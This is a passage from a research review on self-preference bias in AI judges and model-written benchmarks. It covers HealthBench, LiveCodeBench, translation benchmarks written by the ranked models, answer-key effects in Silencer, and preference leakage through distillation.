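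On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the evidence for GPT-5 is thin. Its answers failed only 32 criteria, and as a judge it wrongly passed 7 of them. At the rate it showed for other models, it would have passed about 5, a difference of only two verdicts. The evidence for Qwen3-235B is firmer. It wrongly passed 80% of its own 65 failures, against 62% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's bias is clearer when it judges whole answers. When an answer deserved to lose to another model's, GPT-5 was 1.66 times as likely to avoid giving it a loss if the answer was its own than if it was an unrelated model's (1.10 to 2.35), nearly always by calling a tie.

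The researchers also tried other ways of grading on IFEval with the nine open models. Self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers than when it used a rubric. But asking for an overall score limited self-preference about as well as the rubric did, so the benefit may come from grading one answer at a time. A judge that saw all the criteria at once was slightly less biased than one that saw them one by one.

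More reasoning did not lower the ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% on its default setting to 92% at low reasoning effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56 (1.15 to 2.08). A judge's ratio can rise even while it makes fewer mistakes about its own work, if its mistakes about other models' work fall faster.

### Could harder mistakes explain GPT-5's ratio?

GPT-5 wrote the best code of the twelve models, passing 94% of the test cases. Its remaining mistakes may be so subtle that any judge would miss them, which is the competence problem that Roytburg and colleagues found in earlier studies. There is good evidence that this plays a part. About 65% of GPT-5's failures were in programs on which the twelve judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for the smallest Gemma model, which made more obvious mistakes.

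Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 on programs where the judges averaged between 50% and 70% accuracy. It was 7.4 where they averaged between 70% and 80%, with a wide interval of 1.5 to 15.6. On easier programs, GPT-5 did not wrongly pass any of its own failures.

A stricter check used only test cases that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. On the cases shared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude's (3.1 to 12.8). On those shared with Qwen3-235B, it was 12.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Qwen's (6.5 to 39.0). Harder mistakes therefore explain a good part of the 20-fold ratio, but the remaining ratios are still several times larger than any the study found for most other judges.

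Even this check leaves a possible explanation other than favouritism. Suppose a problem asks for the cheapest route and GPT-5 misreads it as asking for the shortest. As a judge, it will probably misread the problem again and pass its own program. Claude's program may fail the same test case because of a mistake that GPT-5 can detect. Ruling this out would have required programs by other models with the same misreading.

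The other evidence is mixed. When the nine open models guessed which programs they had written, their combined ratio was 1.88 for the programs they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. Among the outputs most predictable to the judge, the ratio was still 1.48, so low perplexity does not seem to explain the whole effect. Both analyses covered only the open models, not GPT-5. On HealthBench, recognised answers had a ratio of just 1.01.

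Having a model grade a sibling is not much safer than having it grade itself. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 11.9 (9.9 to 14.3) for GPT-oss-120B, measured against the same unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 9.0 (7.8 to 10.3) for GPT-5 and 6.0 for itself, as one would expect if GPT-5's mistakes are harder to see. On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio for its sibling was 1.37, while both Claude models were slightly harsher on each other than on unrelated models.

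The exact size of GPT-5's leniency towards GPT-oss-120B is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. A family ratio of 11.9 implies that GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of GPT-oss-120B's failures. That would make GPT-5 1.7 times as likely to pass its own failures as GPT-oss-120B's, but the paper's direct comparison gives a ratio of 5.5.

### HealthBench and its official grader

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models handle conversations about health. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test's software, describes how OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations. About 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% assess accuracy, and the rest assess awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

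Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is afraid of starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for sending her to her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points if it makes up clinical information and 2 if it is too technical. An answer whose only fault is an invented clinical fact should get 14 of 22 points, or 64%, but it gets 100% if the judge overlooks the invention.

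OpenAI wrote HealthBench, made the model that serves as its official grader, GPT-4.1, and sells some of the models that the test ranks. When OpenAI compared the grader with physicians, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Its agreement with physicians was between 55% and 75%, about the same as their agreement with one another.

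In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find out why physicians disagree so often. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. About 82% of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case, while differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4%. Disagreement was more common where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, which suggests that clearer test cases would reduce it.

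A grader can agree with physicians as closely as physicians agree with each other and still be biased. If it makes mistakes in 25% of cases, those mistakes could be spread evenly across models or mostly benefit one, and the overall agreement figure would be the same either way.

A model's rubric score can depend on which model grades it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models against rubrics with different judges, then had two graders score their saved HealthBench answers. The model trained with GPT-4o as its judge scored 33.5% with GPT-4o-mini as grader but 28.5% with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from another family. The same change of grader lowered the score of a model trained with DeepSeek's judge by less than a point. The GPT-trained model had apparently learned to answer in ways that raised its scores from GPT judges but not from GLM.

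OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system made of several AI agents, objects that OpenAI published total scores for its own and competing models without the individual answers or the grader's verdicts. Without these, outsiders cannot check the scores for self-preference. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as graders, also gave the diagnostic system different scores, and an instruction about the length of its answers moved the two graders' scores in opposite directions.

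### How many points self-preference is worth

To express the bias in points, Pombal and colleagues took each judge's HealthBench score for a model, subtracted the score from the five-model vote, and then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve models. The second subtraction removes the judge's general leniency, much like the residuals in *Composition, Not Conversation*. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers round to about 4. The smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 10.9 points.

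The small Gemma judge seems to have favoured its own model family to some extent, though poor judgment could explain part of the result. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, and the small Gemma did underrate GPT-5, the best model, by 12.5 points. But poor judgment alone should have led it to overrate the two Llama models more than the larger Gemma models, which were stronger. Instead, it overrated the Llama models by only 0.5 and 1.6 points and the larger Gemma models by 5.8 and 8.5.

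Whether a 4.6-point bonus changes a ranking depends on how close the models' scores are. In the five-model vote, GPT-5 scored 71% and the next model, GPT-oss-120B, scored 63%, so GPT-5 would have come first even without the bonus. But the models in second to fifth place were less than 6 points apart, so a similar bonus could have reordered them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Qwen and both Llamas had HealthBench ratios below 1, meaning that they caught their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. Sonnet's ratio was 0.93, with an interval that includes 1. A judge whose own answers are weak can get a ratio below 1 without being biased against them, because obvious failures are easy to catch. When the researchers compared Haiku only with models whose answers were about as good, its ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13. The same adjustment lowered Qwen3-235B's ratio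 from 1.12 to 0.95 and left Maverick's at 0.71. GPT-5's fell from 1.54 to 1.38 (1.29 to 1.49), so its bias on HealthBench is fairly secure, but the direction of the bias is not settled for several other judges.

### The criteria most open to bias

The researchers also used a regression on 211,872 verdicts to examine which HealthBench criteria made self-preference worse, controlling for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. Self-preference was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals, where the extra odds of a judge overrating its own answer were 2.2 times those in conversations without a theme label. The figure was similar for global health. It was 6.5 for communication suited to the user's expertise, but the interval ran from about 1.1 to 38, so the true size is very uncertain.

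Criteria with negative points increased the odds by only 8%. Judges may be slightly more reluctant to penalize their own output for a fault than to deny it credit. A simpler comparison also showed more self-preference on very short and very long criteria. The regression found no effect of length, but it tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed an increase at both extremes.

Specific criteria may leave less room for bias. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that graders differed widely when they used general criteria, such as whether an answer was correct, and much less when the criteria named the facts to check. The study did not measure self-preference, but when a grader has to decide for itself what is correct, its own mistakes will affect its grades.

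Specific rubrics also have gaps, and even an impartial grader cannot penalise an error that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues inserted single medical errors, such as a wrong dose, into HealthBench answers, and the score usually did not change. The results were broadly the same when they replaced the grader with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2.

Scores also depend on how a judgment is divided into criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split up criteria that each contained several requirements. Scores fell on HealthBench Professional and mostly rose on a mental health test, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

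### Newer models as medical judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The study then compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

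Comparing how different judges rank the same answer prevents a good model from looking biased just because it wins. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also placed it about second on average. Its measured bias was 0.97 places, which is close to the maximum because an answer in second place can only move up by one. The measure therefore understates how biased the best model might be.

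Removing the rubric made almost no difference. On a sample of 100 questions, judges favoured themselves by 1.26 places when they had no criteria. The experiment is too limited to support Ansari and colleagues' conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their rubric was five broad scales for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and judges could ignore those scores when ranking, so it was a poor test of narrow yes-or-no criteria. The physicians' review of the answers is also incomplete, so it is not yet known whether the judges or their critics were closer to medical opinion.

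*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, found no material advantage of this kind for any model. Three judge models voted on whether answers met its criteria, and eleven of the 25 models tested shared a developer with one of the judges. The researchers rescored the answers without the related judge, allowing for the general drop in scores from having one vote fewer. Meta's models, for instance, lost about as much without the Llama 4 Maverick judge as unrelated models did. Maverick had not favoured Meta's models on HealthBench either, so this result may not apply to a GPT judge.

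### Using a vote as the correct answer

All the HealthBench ratios from Pombal and colleagues depend on the five-model vote, which can be wrong in ways that hide self-preference. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, so its verdicts on its own answers counted toward the vote used to check them. Measured this way, its ratio was 1.00, meaning no measured bias. After the researchers removed its family from the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26 (1.21 to 1.32), and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

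The judges in a majority vote can also share mistakes. The researchers looked at test cases on LiveCodeBench that every model's code had failed, so any passing verdict was wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, they would agree about which programs to pass no more often than chance. Their agreement scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On IFEval the score was 0.31, though from only 60 items, each graded by all five judges. When most judges make the same mistake, their wrong verdict becomes the reference, and a judge that makes that mistake about its own answer is counted as correct.

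In HealthBench's comparison with physicians, the largest judges from the five families scored between 0.61 and 0.68, which is within the normal range for this test. But the physicians disagree too often for their verdicts to show the right answer on every criterion. The vote is a reasonable way to find large differences between judges, but a ratio of 1.03 or 0.96 measured against it means very little, even if its statistical interval is narrow.

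### Committees and disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested two remedies on the benchmarks with ground truth. One was a committee of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, which decided each criterion by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 (3.64 to 4.69) for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude's. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but no individual change on that benchmark was statistically significant. The committee was at least as accurate as its individual members.

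GPT-5's favouritism alone cannot explain the remaining ratio of 4.18, because GPT-5 had one vote and a majority needed three. At least two judges from other developers must also have missed each failure that got through. The committee's ratios also roughly follow coding ability. Gemma (0.41) and Llama (0.48) were the weakest of the five at coding, and their mistakes were presumably easier to spot. Voting thus removed much of the error peculiar to one judge but kept the errors that several judges shared, and shared errors are the main reason panels can fail.

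The other remedy was to drop the criteria on which judges often disagreed. This lowered the average ratio on IFEval, and it is easy to apply because it needs no ground truth. But it also changes what the test measures, because the criteria that judges dispute are often the hard ones. Without them, the test may no longer separate strong models from each other.

Dropping disputed criteria could do more harm in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, more than on any other topic except when to ask for missing information. Model judges were also more likely to overrate themselves on emergency referrals. Dropping the disputed criteria would make the scores look fairer, but it could remove the questions about whether a model sends people to hospital in time. Having physicians review those criteria would keep them in the test,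 but it would require some of the human work that model judges were meant to save.

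## Translation benchmarks written by the models they rank

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark by writing the questions as well as by grading the answers. Xu and colleagues measured both advantages in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote passages, translated one another's passages and scored the results. Each model ranked first on its own benchmark.

### Why the researchers chose Bemba and Aymara

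The models translated from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. Leading models translate widely used languages so well that their scores differ little. In a trial with Chinese, every model scored above 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 6. Each still did best on its own benchmark, but never by more than about 0.05 points.

Developers also have most need of model-written tests in languages with few human-written ones.

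The procedure came from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a framework that needs only two prompts for each task, one for writing the test and one for grading it. Xu and colleagues drew a topic, style and length at random for each passage, so a model might have to write a short, humorous passage about vaccination programmes. In the standard version, the model also wrote a reference translation, but the judge scored translations without it.

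The experiment had three conditions, each with 200 passages per language pair. In the first, a model wrote the passages and MetricX, a program trained to score translations, graded the results. In the second, the model judged translations of human-written passages from the FLORES-200 collection. In the third, the model wrote the passages and judged the translations.

### Calculating the bias from ranks

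For each passage, the researchers ranked the three translations by score, with 1 as the best rank, and then averaged each model's ranks. The bias of a model *m* is:

bias(*m*) = mean rank of *m* on its own benchmark − average of its mean ranks on the other models' benchmarks

A negative number means that the model did better on its own benchmark than on its rivals'. Across the four languages translated into English, Gemini's mean rank was 1.222 on its own benchmark and 1.509 and 1.457 on the other two:

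1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457) ÷ 2 = 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261

The same calculation gives −0.294 for GPT-4.1 and −0.550 for Claude, so Claude ranked itself a little over half a place higher than the other models ranked it.

The mean ranks for Bemba show what this does to a leaderboard:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
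| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Each column has a different winner, and someone choosing a Bemba translator from one of these benchmarks would end up with the model that wrote it. The evidence of bias is weaker for GPT-4.1 than for the other two models. It ranked almost as well on Gemini's benchmark (1.21) as on its own (1.18), and the statistical intervals overlap. Nearly all of its measured bias in Bemba comes from its poor result on Claude's benchmark.

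The bias also varied by language. Gemini showed none in Kurdish (0.005), while Claude's was −0.425. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, since a translation that scores slightly higher gains as much as one that is far better.

### Writing the test and judging it

| Role of the model | Passages | Scorer | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test writer | Its own | MetricX | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
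| Test writer and judge | Its own | Itself | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Judge | Human-written | Itself | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

The first row isolates the effect of writing the test. Google makes both MetricX and Gemini, so MetricX could conceivably favour Gemini's translations. But a constant bias would improve Gemini's rank on all three sets of passages and largely cancel out in the subtraction.

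Letting the test writer also act as judge increased the bias by 0.137 for Gemini, 0.055 for GPT-4.1 and 0.457 for Claude. The last row casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the two roles amplify each other. Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when judging human-written passages than when they held both roles. If the two effects simply added up, the combined bias would be −0.426 for Gemini, −0.682 for GPT-4.1 and −0.396 for Claude, but only Claude's actual bias was larger. The researchers caution that the last row uses different passages and is not directly comparable.

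The table supports the conclusions that either role can bias the result and that a model with both roles is more biased than one that only writes the test. The exact figures are less reliable, because the paper gives Gemini's bias as a test writer as −0.124 in one place and −0.174 in another.

### Passages that suit their author

A model can do well on passages it wrote by avoiding anything it cannot translate. To check for this, the researchers compared passages that a model wrote together with a reference translation and passages it wrote without one. MetricX assigns penalties for errors, and in Bemba, Gemini's penalty was 8.49 points on passages written without a translation but 2.73 on those written with one. The penalty also fell for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89), though by much less. In Aymara, it fell for all three models.

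An easier test is biased only if its passages are easier for the model that wrote them than for other models. When the models wrote passages without translations and then judged the results, the bias averaged −0.44 over the three models and two languages, compared with −0.42 when they wrote translations too. The models probably did avoid difficult material, but this seems to explain little of their advantage.

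Xu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining bias to what they call a model's "dialect", the narrow and repetitive way it writes a language it handles poorly. They measured similarity with chrF, which scores how much two texts overlap in short sequences of characters. They averaged each passage's scores against the five most similar passages by the same model, then against the five most similar by each rival. GPT-4.1's Aymara passages scored 40.8 against one another, 33.5 against Gemini's and 32.4 against Claude's. In both Bemba and Aymara, each model's passages were most similar to its other passages, although the topics varied. In English, this difference nearly disappeared for Gemini and Claude.

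Some of the repetition was a malfunction. In 22.3% of Gemini's passages and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, a four-word sequence recurred at least ten times. One Aymara passage about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini translated the whole string as "carrying out various other activities", which was presumably the intended meaning.

This kind of repair gave Gemini a small advantage. Of the 89 broken passages Gemini wrote, the published percentages imply that it translated 12 cleanly, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. A few passages out of 400 cannot account for much of the bias. Claude wrote no broken passages and still had the largest bias when it both wrote and judged.

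If repetitive writing causes the bias, choosing more varied passages should reduce it. The researchers took three sets of 50 passages from each model's 200: the most similar to one another, the least similar, and a random set.

| Passages | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

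The difference between the most and least similar passages was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. Against the random set, the more practical comparison, the filter removed about a quarter of Gemini's bias and almost none of Claude's. Variety helps a little, but a developer could not rely on it to make the test fair.

### Less bias when translating out of English

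When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.145, and some were slightly positive. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because all three models write varied English, so none has a very distinctive style in it.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared when people had written the passages. On human-written passages, the models' biases as judges ranged from −0.44 to −0.30 for translations into English, but from −0.11 to 0.10 for translations out of it. Repeated mistakes could explain the difference. A model that misreads a Bemba word when translating will probably misread it again when judging, but it would seldom misread an English passage.

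Roytburg and colleagues give translation into a poorly covered language as an example of a task where a judge may favour its own output because it judges poorly. General ignorance would not produce the pattern in the ranking experiment, since a judge that scored at random would treat all three translators alike. A judge that repeated its own misreadings when scoring would favour its own translations, and one that recognised its own style might do so too.

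### What rivals' rankings cannot prove

The bias formula uses the other models' benchmarks as an unbiased baseline, but those benchmarks also favour the models that wrote them. Suppose three translators are equally good and never tie, so each should have a mean rank of 2. Each benchmark improves its author's rank by 0.2 and worsens the other two models' ranks by 0.1. A model then ranks 1.8 on its own benchmark and 2.1 on the others, so its measured bias is −0.3, although its own benchmark improved its rank by only 0.2.

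An impartial benchmark could look biased. If one of the three models gained nothing from its own benchmark, it would rank 2.0 there and 2.1 on its rivals' benchmarks, for a measured bias of −0.1. Claude's measured bias as a test writer is about the same, at −0.093, so its rivals' bias could account for all of it. The correction for the real experiment is uncertain because ties were common. The three ranks on Gemini's Bemba benchmark add up to 3.85, but would add up to 6 without ties.

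If all three benchmarks were impartial, the results would not so consistently favour the models that wrote them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some of these benchmarks are biased, but it does not measure well how biased each one is. It also cannot detect a fault that all three share. If none of the models could handle Aymara idioms and all of them left idioms out of their benchmarks, the benchmarks would agree but still overstate how well the models translate Aymara. Fluent human raters could find such a fault, but models were used because human work in these languages was scarce.

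### Wrong answer keys in mathematics and knowledge tests

Mathematics and general knowledge already have large human-written tests, so researchers can compare a model-written test with something other than its rivals' opinions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests to match existing human ones. They allowed for differences in difficulty by comparing each model with a group of reference models:

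relative score(*m*) = accuracy of *m* ÷ average accuracy of the reference models on the same test

bias(*m*) = relative score on the test that *m* wrote − relative score on the human-written test

A positive number in this formula means that the model favours itself. Suppose a chatbot gets 77% on a lease test that it wrote, while the reference models average 70%. Its relative score is 77/70, or 1.10. If it and the reference models all get 60% on a lawyer's version of the test, its relative score there is 1.00, and its bias is the difference, 0.10. The seven models had an average bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on the knowledge test.

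To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time:

| Change | Bias in mathematics | Bias in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewrites human questions in its own style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The model chooses the questions, with outside wording and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The model writes the answer key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key had by far the largest effect, because a model taking the test often repeats the mistakes it made when writing the key. The three effects add up to more than the total bias, so they must overlap.

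Yuan and colleagues also give a proof that models agree with their own keys more than with one another's, on average. For two models that give answer *y* with probabilities *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*), it comes down to:

average agreement with own key − agreement with the other's key = ½ × sum over *y* of (*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))²

When two models have different probabilities of choosing each answer, they agree more on average with their own answer keys than with each other's. Suppose a question about a lease has two options, and one model chooses the first 90% of the time while the other chooses it 30% of the time. They agree with their own keys 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%, but with each other's only 34% of the time. This 36-point advantage is the square of the difference between their probabilities of choosing the first option (0.6² = 0.36), so it cannot be negative, and it does not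 depend on which option is correct. The calculation assumes that each model draws its key and its test answer independently from the same probabilities.

### Pooling several test writers

The researchers' method for removing the bias is also called *Silencer*. The models first pool their lists of topics, so that none writes only about its strongest topics. Each model writes its questions, and a randomly chosen model rewords them. The model that wrote each question then sees all the models' answers and reconsiders its answer key. The method then combines the separate tests, taking more questions from those whose results agree with the combined result and recalculating each test's share until the shares stop changing.

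Averaged across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Pooling the tests produced most of the reduction in bias. For mathematics tests generated by the main method, the changes to topics, wording and answer keys lowered the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it further to 0.014. Dilution alone would account for much of this drop. If three models contribute equally, only a third of the questions favour any one of them, which would reduce a bias of 0.100 to 0.033. The measured bias was 0.031 with three test writers and 0.008 with seven.

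Dilution spreads the advantage among models whose developers contributed questions, but doesn't remove it. A model whose developer contributed none could still be at a slight disadvantage against them.

Pooling also helps less when the models writing the test are similar. If most of them give the same wrong answer to a question, the model that wrote it will find its mistake confirmed when it rechecks its answer key. Similar models may even write the same questions. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models from about nine developers write 420 questions, and found only 346 distinct tasks among them.

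*Silencer* uses human-written tests as its standard, but models may have seen the questions in training, which would raise their scores on those tests and make their bias look smaller than it is. The paper reports statistical signs of this exposure in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in knowledge. Its experiments on the causes of bias also used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators, although two of the models under study were OpenAI's. The method requires about 30% more model use, which is probably its least serious limitation.

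### Evidence from other model-written tests

Xu and colleagues extended their procedure to open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. A model wrote questions in English or Bemba with a given topic, style and difficulty, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 6. One English question was a rhyming riddle about the finances of the City of London. Few people are likely to ask a chatbot that, so a test of this kind can misrepresent what users want even if it favours no model.

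A strong effect has since appeared in English, in a test with a fixed answer key. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of paired conversations. A model wrote both conversations and planted one flaw in the worse one, and the judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 models stayed in nearly the same order. The second version used only 107 pairs, against 652 in the first, and had no human check, but random error is unlikely to have moved only the two models that wrote the tests so far.

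Other studies find little or no advantage on average, with some large exceptions. In *Agents-as-Peers*, models scored an average of only 0.039 points higher out of 10 on their own questions, excluding their ratings of themselves, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok 0.47 lower. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found mostly modest family effects across nine test sets, with exceptions for particular families and subjects.

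*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, reports that models have an average advantage of only 0.5 points on tasks written by models from their own family. But GLM-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. Without its family's tasks, it drops from a clear second place to level with the third-placed model.

A difference like that may only mean that one family writes easier tasks. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) has the same problem. GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 at finding relevant information in data written by two GPT models, but 0.564 in data written by Claude Sonnet 4. Since GPT-5 was the only model in the comparison, Claude's data could have been harder for all models. *DevBench* (2026), a coding test, adjusted for which family had written each task and found no significant advantage for models from that family.

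Model-written tests may also be safer when the model supplies only the wording. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) fixes the facts about each fictional patient before a model writes the medical records. When its developers replaced Kimi, the original writer, with a GPT model, the ranking stayed essentially the same. This fits *Silencer*'s finding that style contributes much less to the bias than wrong answers do.

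### When a model-written test can be trusted

Xu and colleagues still consider model-written benchmarks useful for ranking less capable models, and less risky in languages that the test-writing model writes well. On Bemba, the benchmarks from Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three open models in the same order, with Google's Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third. Gemma gained no advantage on the benchmark from Gemini, which Google also makes. Its mean rank there was 1.125, compared with 1.110 and 1.160 on the other two. The benchmarks differed most on Qwen, which GPT-4.1's placed about a quarter of a rank lower than the others did.

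The three open models were at least 0.45 ranks apart on every benchmark, so a bias of that size could not have changed their order. They had also written none of the passages, which may matter more than their lower capability. The 19 other models in *RankJudge* included some of the strongest available, and their order hardly depended on which model was the author either. A model-written test is therefore safer for comparing models that had no part in writing it. If a developer has to include its own model, it can have models from several developers write the tasks and score each model only on tasks written by other families, as *DynamicMCPBench* does in a second version of its leaderboard.

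## Judges scoring models trained on their output

A judge model can have a conflict of interest even if it never scores its own answers, because the model it scores may have been trained on its output. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage*, presented at ICLR 2026, that judges often favoured students they had taught. The researchers call this preference leakage because the student picks up the teacher's preferences from the training data, which raises its score when the teacher is the judge.

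Suppose the company in the lease example has a commercial model write 30,000 sample answers for tenants, trains its chatbot on them, and then uses the same commercial model as the judge. The chatbot learns some law from the answers, but it also picks up the commercial model's style, such as ending every answer with a list of next steps. If the judge gives higher scores for that style, the results overstate the quality of the advice.

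### How the leakage score works

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. This produced three students from each small model, differing only in which teacher wrote their training answers. The researchers used small models with no prior instruction training, because that training often uses other models' text. The teachers then compared pairs of students on two public tests of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

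With no ground truth for these questions, the researchers compared the judges with each other. For each student in a pair, they took the win rate from its own teacher and the win rate from the rival's teacher:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates

The leakage score is the average excess of the two students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave it 36.8%, so each judge favored its own student. The average of the two win rates is 45.95%, and 55.1% exceeds it by 19.9%. The excess for Gemini's student is 16.9%, which makes the leakage score 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates, which here is 18.3 percentage points.

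| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The pairs that include Gemini show clear leakage, and the pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows none. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its average leakage scores were 10% to 15% when paired with GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero or slightly below when paired with Llama.

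Two biased judges can still produce a score near zero. If GPT-4o and Llama like the same style and both their students write in it, neither judge has a reason to prefer its own student, but both might prefer either student to a model that writes differently. A high score doesn't show which judge is biased, so three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their choices, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for answer quality, also found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their families, while Llama judges did not.

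*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a better measure for judges that score their own or a related model's answers. It calculates how much more the judge favors those answers than human labels do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs, but the study only tested judges scoring the same model or one from the same family, not models distilled from the judge.

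### Closer and more distant ties

Li and colleagues define three relations between the model that writes the training data and the judge. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, through further training of the same model or through training on its output. Or they can belong to the same model family. The researchers tested these relations with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

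| Relation | Writers of the training data | Judges | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | Mistral models trained on the judges' output | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | Mistral models trained on the judges' output | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
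| Same family, different series | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the final student was trained on text from a Mistral model that had itself been trained on the judge's text. The bias hardly shrank, even though the student was never trained on the judge's text directly. A developer that checks only which model wrote the student's training data would miss this connection.

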